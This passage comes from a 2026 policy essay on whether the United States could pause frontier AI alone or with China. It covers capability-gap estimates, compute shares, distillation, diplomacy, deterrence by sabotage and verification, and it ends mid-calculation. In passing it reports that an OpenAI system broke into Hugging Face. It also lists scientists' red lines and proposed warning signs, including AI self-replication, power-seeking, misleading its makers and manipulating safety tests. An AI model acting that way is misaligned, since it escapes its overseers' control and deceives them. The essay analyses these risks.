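The best-documented estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI fits an ability score to each model and a difficulty score to each benchmark task, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times better.

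DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on them.

Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, which was 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Such small percentage gaps can still mean a lag of many months, because the best models already score near the maximum on many benchmarks and have little room left to pull ahead. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science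 questions, CAISI recorded 96 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90 percent for DeepSeek V4, so DeepSeek's model got two and a half times as many questions wrong. On CAISI's private software test, the scores were 78 and 44 percent.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's assumed lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model's hacking ability "significantly below" that of the latest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in the tests, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top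 American models. Hacking is one of the abilities that make people want a pause, so this result bears more directly on the defection objection than a chatbot ranking does.

Moonshot's next model, released in October, scored 55 on a composite of ten tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In early December, the best closed models, which only their developers can run, were 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

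Converting a gap in points into months takes some judgement. Capabilities rise in jumps as labs release new models, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, with the one just below it, or with a smooth line through all of them. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth lines. The result also depends on how fast the analyst assumes the frontier is moving. The research institute Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by 8 points on its capabilities index, or four months. But it also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months.

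Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Eight months is a fair working figure for the lead, but it could easily be off by several months either way. All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out anything companies have not released.

### A much larger gap in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and that its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is about 10 percent. It is about 18 percent by number of chips, but many of China's chips are weaker models. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

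Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, somewhat more than those shares imply, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. AI systems now do part of the research, so more chips mean more experiments and more artificial researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research is hard to divide into parallel tasks, so the US lab might be only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that speed, a US lab that had lost its entire lead would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and rebuild an eight-month lead in about nine months.

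That calculation suits pacing better than a full stop, because a lab that has stopped research gets no research speed from its chips. National totals can also mislead, because China has to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, as *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues. CSIS judged that China could match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. China still lags in concentrating its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

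### The arithmetic of stopping alone

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for D months. Let r be the rival's speed during the pause relative to its speed before. The remaining lead, in months of the rival's earlier progress, is

L − rD.

If the leader is eight months ahead and pauses for six months, a rival that keeps its old speed (r = 1) cuts the lead to two months, and one that slows to half speed (r = 0.5) cuts it to five. The table shows the lead after a six-month pause for the whole range of Epoch's estimates. A negative number means the rival has overtaken the leader.

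| Lead at the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 8 months | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 14 months | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The Future of Life Institute claims that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. That would hold today if the lead matches the central estimate, but not if the lead is at the bottom of the range and the rival keeps up its pace.

If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old speed instead of pausing, its remaining lead is L − (r − s)D. A leader at half speed loses none of its lead if the rival also falls to half speed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the rival's speed, r, which nobody has measured.

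### Would the rival slow down too?

Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, the use of American models in research, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The larger the second part is, the more a US slowdown should slow China.

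On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

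Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, takes a view close to the US official's. It describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Anthropic is a victim of this practice and competes with the firms it accuses, so it has reason to stress the practice's importance. The essay *America First* is more cautious. It says that Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something", but that Chinese labs have also pioneered techniques now central to American models. It still concludes that slowing US labs would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere.

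r would not necessarily fall to a half on the first day of a pause, because a pause on training leaves existing models on sale, and a follower eight months behind can go on distilling them. Distillation can help it catch up but would help it much less to overtake, because by then it has no stronger model to copy. So the rival would probably keep most of its speed while it catches up and slow down as it reaches the frontier. If so, the estimate of a five-month lead left at r = 0.5 is too optimistic for a short pause, and the fear of being left far behind after a long one is exaggerated.

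American companies could lower r by blocking distillation and protecting their models from theft. Parrack thinks a slowdown would give them time to do that, and calls the current lead "functionally illusory" if China can reach the same level through distillation or theft. Tilmanr and Schaeffer also put distillation first, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

Other factors could push r above 1. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China also trains far more science and engineering graduates, and its government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. An American pause might lead Beijing to spend more, or some American researchers to work elsewhere.

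Money and electricity can't quickly replace chips, however. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. New chip factories take years to build, so they could hardly change the outcome of a six-month pause. Chinese firms can get computing power faster by renting American chips abroad. The same paper cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. If a pause reduced American demand for chips, Chinese firms might be able to rent more of them.

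China may not be trying to reach the frontier first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, observers call its strategy "fast follow", which means catching up on chips and winning on applications such as manufacturing, where China is already strong. This strategy depends on someone else advancing the frontier. Vagle (2026) goes further in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that anyone who expects pacing to let China win has misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the American fear around 1960 of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

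### Saving the lead for a surgical pause

If the leader can stop for only a few months before rivals catch up, it makes sense to choose those months carefully. Under Scott Alexander's "surgical pause", the leader would continue for now and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers could then study a system close to the one they fear, which should teach them more than studying a much weaker one.

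Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and wants to keep two months in reserve. If China keeps working at the same speed, the United States can pause for six months. If it pauses when the dangerous capability is still four months of work away, researchers will spend the pause studying a system that lacks the capability they most need to understand. After resuming, the United States will take four more months to reach that capability, with China two months behind, and it won't be able to pause again without using its reserve. If it pauses too late, the dangerous system will already exist. OpenAI's summer halt, for example, came after its system had broken into Hugging Face.

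To time the pause well, a government would need to know how large the lead is and how close AI is to becoming dangerous. Estimates of the lead alone differ by as much as ten months. Capabilities also arrive in jumps, and a model may show a dangerous ability only after training, when someone tests it.

The lead could shrink before the leader uses it to pause. If AI starts to speed up research and both countries double their pace, a gap that would have taken the follower eight months to cross takes four. Parrack's argument implies that the lead would grow instead, because the side with more chips should accelerate more. Which effect is stronger matters a great deal for a surgical pause, which depends on the lead at the critical moment rather than the lead today.

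Stopping would also be politically difficult, because the leader would have to do it when success looked nearest and its rival might be close behind. A government that intends to do this needs to agree well in advance on what would trigger a stop and who has the authority to order it.

### Breakout from a mutual pause

In a mutual pause r is zero, so the lead should stay the same. This holds only if the agreement stops both sides at their current capabilities. If it bans only models more capable than the best existing one, Chinese labs can train up to that limit without breaking the agreement, while American labs stay at it. After a long enough pause, the two sides would be level.

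Hardware creates a further problem because computing capacity could keep growing while training stopped. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it would rise by about 80 percent in six months and elevenfold in two years. Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that would bring a sixfold increase in two years.

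If a country broke the pause after two years, the models that once gave the leader its advantage would therefore matter much less than the chips and know-how each side had by then.

Parrack's ratio of American to Chinese capacity is nine to one. If American construction stopped along with training, because investors expected no revenue from new models, and a Chinese state programme expanded capacity 3.3-fold a year, China would draw level in about 22 months. A Chinese lab whose compute grew at that rate would make up the 3.5-fold advantage of a leading American lab in about 13 months. If American capacity instead doubled every year, China would need more than four years to catch up nationally, and if both countries grew equally fast, it would never catch up.

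China could not easily keep up that pace at present. The American share of new compute has been rising, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. On current trends, the United States is better placed to break out than China. Anyone worried about a Chinese breakout has to assume that the United States adds compute more slowly, export controls weaken, or China concentrates its chips much better than the Americans do.

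Supporters of a long pause can reply that it should also cover hardware, by limiting new chip factories, new data centres or the number of chips on one site. Such a freeze would remove most of the danger, but it would also ration services that a pause on training was supposed to leave alone, because the same chips run existing models for customers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to take part because they supply essential parts of the industry. A freeze would also hold China at about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is a lot to ask of a country whose consent the pause requires. Letting China build up to parity would be fairer, but the United States would give up its largest advantage.

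A six-month pause hardly needs such a rule, because neither side can transform its position in that time, but a pause of several years does. The longer the pause campaigners want, the more of the economy their agreement has to cover.

### Export controls as a way to buy time

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. These controls could reduce how much the United States would lose by pausing later. They lengthen its lead, and they lower r by limiting how much compute a rival can add during the pause.

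Anthropic's paper presents two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington blocks chip smuggling, restricts the renting of chips abroad and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it does none of this, and Chinese labs are a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would press companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-month American pause would use up half of a 12-month lead but a quarter of a 24-month one.

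Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the senators that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor within American control. The best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and companies made probably about a hundred times as many of them. The most advanced chipmaking machines come only from the Dutch firm ASML, which cannot legally sell them to China.

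But a lead gives room to slow down only if someone is willing to use it. In its paper, Anthropic wanted "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, but did not propose a pause. Trump cited America's large lead as a reason not to slow down. Anthropic has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If its rivals kept their speed, the delay would shorten the company's lead by the same amount.

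It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, which a critic could take as a sign of failure. Anthropic blames loopholes, and Chhabra asks where the contest would stand without the controls. The shortage of compute may also have led Chinese labs to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that labs short of compute can compete this way. Anthropic answers that finding such efficiencies takes a lot of compute.

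Critics also say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* had heard from many people that the "chip war" had only helped Chinese companies. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its major chip programmes years before the controls. That is true, but the controls could still have sped those programmes up. Faster Chinese progress in chipmaking would matter little during a short pause, but over a decade America could lose the advantage that the controls protect.

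The controls may also intensify the rivalry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Katzke and Futerman argued that Beijing might see it as a threat to its survival. Even if it did not, a government that regards the controls as an attempt to hold it down has reason to distrust an offer to freeze AI development while it is behind. Controls could then reduce what America would lose by pausing alone, while making a joint pause harder to agree. The evidence for this political effect is much weaker than for the compute gap, which Epoch can trace through customs records.

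## Whether China would agree to slow down, and what could induce it

By early December 2026, China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI with the United States and to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. Neither country had agreed to slow down. Whether China ever would depends partly on what kind of pause the Americans offer, and partly on whether Beijing trusts them to keep to it.

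### From "fearmongering" to Shenzhen

China and the United States had made one small agreement about AI before 2026. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. The agreement restricted the military use of AI but not its development.

The question of a slowdown reached Beijing in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for one over the weekend of the 12th. China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

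Even so, Chinese and US negotiators held a first dialogue on AI at a round of trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington that month, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Few observers hoped for much from the visit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers to "expect little agreement". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks, which turned out to be about right.

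At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits, in contrast to Trump, who had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, and Chinese companies went on training larger models afterwards.

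The governments announced the results as the visit ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, which said the two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said China had agreed to the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US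 ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted a week later that the talks had not yet taken place and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. By early December no public report showed that the dialogue had met separately since September.

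The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeats the line about human control. The report does not mention weapons. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

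None of this commits either country to slowing AI development. Both could keep the military understanding perfectly, with a human in charge of every missile, and still start their largest training runs. The autumn's diplomacy does show that the foreign ministry's first reaction was not final, since Beijing went from "fearmongering" to "important pathway" in only two weeks. But China gives up almost nothing by talking, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence that it would accept limits.

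### What Chinese scientists have signed

Better evidence that Chinese experts take the danger seriously comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Chinese signatories to the meetings' statements have included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

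The first meeting, in England in October 2023, called for governments to register the most powerful models and to define red lines that would require developers to shut a system down at once. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spelled out five such lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
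- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund verification research. Participants at the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

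The scientists did not call for an immediate pause at any of these meetings, but their red lines imply that a developer whose next model might cross one would have to pause until it could show that the model would not. OpenAI's system arguably crossed the fourth line in July 2026 when it broke into Hugging Face.

These scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, any more than the American signatories speak for Trump. Their statements show that some influential people in China believe AI could escape human control. Whether the government would accept a burdensome limit because of that belief is a separate and much less certain question, though American critics often conflate the two.

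Scott Singer, who researches Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks China's position may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, China's lag complicates the timing of any agreement, because a country eight months behind will tend to see such signs later than the leader, whose next models may by then be much more dangerous. The incident channel could shorten that delay if American officials used it to describe what had gone wrong in American laboratories and persuaded their Chinese counterparts that the warnings were sincere.

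### What a trailing country gains from a pause

A country that is behind has more reason than the leader to want both to stop, because it is less likely to win if they don't. Suppose again that catastrophe is worth 0 and one's own clean victory is worth 1. Let each country value a clean victory by the other at 0.3, and let a race carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If China has a 20 percent chance of finishing first, racing is worth

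0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35

to China. For the United States, with an 80 percent chance of finishing first, the same sum gives about 0.69. A mutual pause that was worth 0.6 to each of them would attract China and put the Americans off. The numbers are invented, but they fit Trump's refusal to slow down while the United States is ahead.

China might refuse because it expects to catch up. If it puts its chance of winning at 50 percent, racing is worth 0.52 to it, and the pause has to offer more. It might also refuse because the pause would leave it behind for good, making the pause worth much less than 0.6 to it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think Beijing will reject any deal that locks in such a disadvantage.

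Not every pause would have that effect. With an American lead of eight months, the outcome depends on where each side has to stop.

| Terms | What happens to the eight-month lead | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | It lasts as long as the agreement does | China |
| Both slow to half speed | China takes 16 months to reach today's American level | China |
| Both stop at today's American level | China draws level after about eight months | United States |

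Under pacing (the second row), if both countries halve their speed, the follower needs twice as long to reach the point where the leader is now. This drawback is easy to overlook because both countries keep moving, which makes pacing sound fairer than a freeze.

A common ceiling, in the last row, would be a smaller American concession than it looks, because the United States would keep its advantage in computing power, about nine to one by Parrack's estimate, and could use it to pull ahead if China cheated. China would get models as capable as America's, and the United States would keep most of its insurance against cheating. Of the three arrangements, this one seems the most likely to give both governments something they want.

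This arrangement is awkward for anyone who supports a pause on safety grounds, because Chinese laboratories would be free to build systems as capable as the best American ones, including the hacking abilities that prompted OpenAI to stop. If today's best models are already too dangerous, the ceiling has to be lower, and American companies would have to withdraw systems they already sell or control them more tightly than their Chinese rivals control equivalent ones. Beijing might also ask for relief from chip controls, since nine-to-one odds in a future breakout would hardly look equal, but every chip the Americans sold would make a Chinese breakout easier.

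### Why a pause can look like containment

Singer attributes the foreign ministry's dismissal partly to fierce opposition to American attempts to contain China's economic growth. Officials in Beijing could see a slowdown as another such attempt. Amodei, whose appeal the ministry dismissed, runs a company that wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead, and a pause that followed would make that longer lead permanent.

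On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who hear this may well suspect that a call for everyone to stop is meant to keep America ahead.

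In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall says he reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anecdote from an American who favours a deal, so it proves little about official policy, but it suggests that the arms-control comparison, which campaigners use to show that rivals can cooperate, may remind Chinese listeners that the Soviet Union collapsed.

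The suspicion that American proposals for a slowdown are meant to hold China down is partly justified, since some Americans do want one only on terms that preserve their lead. Beijing could test the suspicion by seeing whether the United States would offer a ceiling that let Chinese laboratories catch up, or relax chip controls in exchange for inspections. A government that merely wanted to hold China down would do neither. Because either offer would require the United States to give up some of its advantage, Beijing could learn more about American motives from it than from another speech on shared risks.

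### Why China might expect America to defect

The objection that a rival would defect applies equally from China's side. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Beijing has "every reason to defect" if it restrains its developers while believing that American laboratories are secretly advancing.

American chip policy gives China some reason to doubt that the United States would stick to a pause. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes how the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume sales of AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and by December had approved Nvidia's more capable H200. The new restrictions before Shenzhen came less than a year later, amid differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Bessent himself had made public. Some of these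 changes favoured China, but a pause lasting years needs partners whose policies last longer than a few months. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described the controls as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and strict enforcement.

A new president could undo a deal with China as well as a chip licence. Biden made the Lima agreement two months before leaving office. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama's administration had negotiated with Iran. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He presumably meant this as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029. A treaty would be harder for a successor to abandon than a personal understanding, but it would need the votes of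 two thirds of the Senate, and Trump's party has just lost the midterm elections.

China could also fear a secret American programme. If a pause covered only companies, the armed forces or intelligence agencies might carry on with classified research. The United States built the first atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, then its ally. American AI companies already work closely with the government on national security, as Singer notes, so their staff and equipment would be available for a secret programme.

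This last fear is probably the weakest of the three. The United States would find it hard to hide a frontier project for long, because its journalists and courts are independent and its AI researchers often resign in public. None of that applies in China, so Americans have more reason to worry about a covert breach there. China has more reason to worry that the United States would openly quit the agreement and race ahead, since the Americans have most of the chips and a new president could announce that the agreement was over. An agreement designed only to catch secret training would address the American worry but not the Chinese one.

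### Threatening to throttle trade

Goldstein and Salib's answer to China's reluctance is to make refusal more expensive. They argue that Washington should be prepared to use a threat of "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal on pacing. Such a threat would work in four steps:

1. The United States offers terms that would bind both countries.
2. It specifies which supplies China would lose by refusing.
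3. China compares the deal with a race that it would have to run under those restrictions.
4. If China accepts, the supplies continue, and if it later cheats, the United States cuts them off.

Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict. In the invented numbers above, suppose that China has an even chance of winning and values the offered pause at 0.45. It will refuse, because racing is worth 0.52. If restricting its computing power would cut its chance of winning to 20 percent, racing would be worth only 0.35, so the threat of restriction could persuade China to accept the pause on the same terms.

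The main objection is that China may not believe an American threat to start a trade war over AI training runs. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of disrupted trade was already reshaping American chip controls in Beijing's favour. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted exports of them during the trade dispute of 2025. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. Trump went to Shenzhen intending to ask Xi to buy more from American farmers, and his need for Chinese soybean orders makes such a threat less credible. Bessent said afterwards that the United States did not want to separate the two economies.

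It is also unclear how much the United States has left to threaten China with. China cannot legally buy the best American chips now. It can buy the H200 with a licence, but Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", as Chinese companies try to build their own supply. Washington can no longer threaten to restrict rented chips, because it did so in November. It could offer to lift those restrictions, but China would have to believe that they would stay lifted. Threats also depend on China's trust, because Beijing gains nothing by giving in if it expects the controls to tighten whatever it does.

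### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree on the signs that should make them slow down, rather than negotiate over the speed of AI development itself. The two countries disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that copies itself or helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

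The first step in this proposal is a list of early warning signs. Wagman suggests rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in computing use, and working practices that leave humans less able to see what autonomous systems are doing. Second, the parties decide which development steps each sign would slow or stop. Third, when the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, the parties slow or stop those steps before anyone reaches it. Finally, the agreement has to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that keeping the rules is in each side's interest. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and trust is unnecessary.

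This is close to what Yao, Zhang and their colleagues have already signed, so it is easier to imagine China accepting it. It also requires nothing until the danger is near, so neither government has to give up progress it regards as safe. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose risk group Wagman chaired, offers a partial model for the penalties. It publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Governments tighten their laws to get off the list, whether or not they trust the task force.

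The biggest difficulty is deciding which country has to stop after a warning. American models will normally show the warning signs first. If each country has to stop only when its own models show them, the United States stops and China carries on for perhaps eight months until it reaches the same point. If both countries must stop after a warning in either, China has to halt while it is behind, because of evidence from an American laboratory that it may not be allowed to inspect. Wagman's design therefore postpones the argument over second place, and the two sides would have to resume it when they had the least time.

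The signs are also open to dispute. Computing use can be measured, but whether manipulation of a test is "increasingly sophisticated" is a matter of judgement, and the company making that judgement will usually have money at stake. A government that wanted to continue development could always ask for another round of testing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

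Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a state to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. The threatened state therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It could start with spying, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. If each side knows the other can do this, neither expects a rush to build superintelligence to succeed, and both hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a wider war. They oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because they expect China to respond with this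 kind of sabotage.

In the payoff terms used earlier, sabotage lowers T, the value of racing alone. Let X be the value to the racer of a wrecked project and the conflict around it, and let p be the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing alone stops being attractive when

p > (T − R) / (T − X).

If T = 0.95, R = 0.9 and X = 0.3, sabotage has to succeed only about 8 percent of the time to deter racing. If a mutual pause is worth 0.7 instead of 0.9, it has to succeed about 38 percent of the time. MAIM therefore deters a government that is only slightly tempted to race much more easily than one that thinks it would lose a great deal by holding back.

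Nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, such as a missile launch, and AI development has no equivalent. Capabilities rise from one model to the next, so a state that waits for proof that its rival is close to superintelligence may wait too long. A state that acts early may start a war with a nuclear power by attacking an ordinary commercial data centre. Even a successful attack might delay the rival by only months, because bombs do not destroy the research methods that made the project possible. I think the proposal's most serious weakness is that it prevents a race only if leaders on both sides judge an unclear threshold in roughly the same way.

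MAIM also requires each country's AI projects to stay vulnerable, but American companies are trying to make theirs more secure. Anthropic, for example, gave better security as one reason for delaying its next model. Defences that stop Chinese laboratories from copying American work would also make it harder for Chinese agents to track its progress or interfere with it. If the defences succeeded, Beijing would lose the milder forms of sabotage first, leaving it to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

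## Catching a cheat: verification and the record of earlier treaties

A pause agreement depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Campaigners hope to get this knowledge through *verification*, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. Critics reply that a determined state could hide a training run, and that states always cheat. How easily a state could hide a training run depends mainly on how large the run has to be.

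### The size of a secret training run

Suppose a government that has promised to stop decides to train a model secretly with 10^27 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the threshold PauseAI proposed in 2024. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In practice it manages perhaps 4 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs

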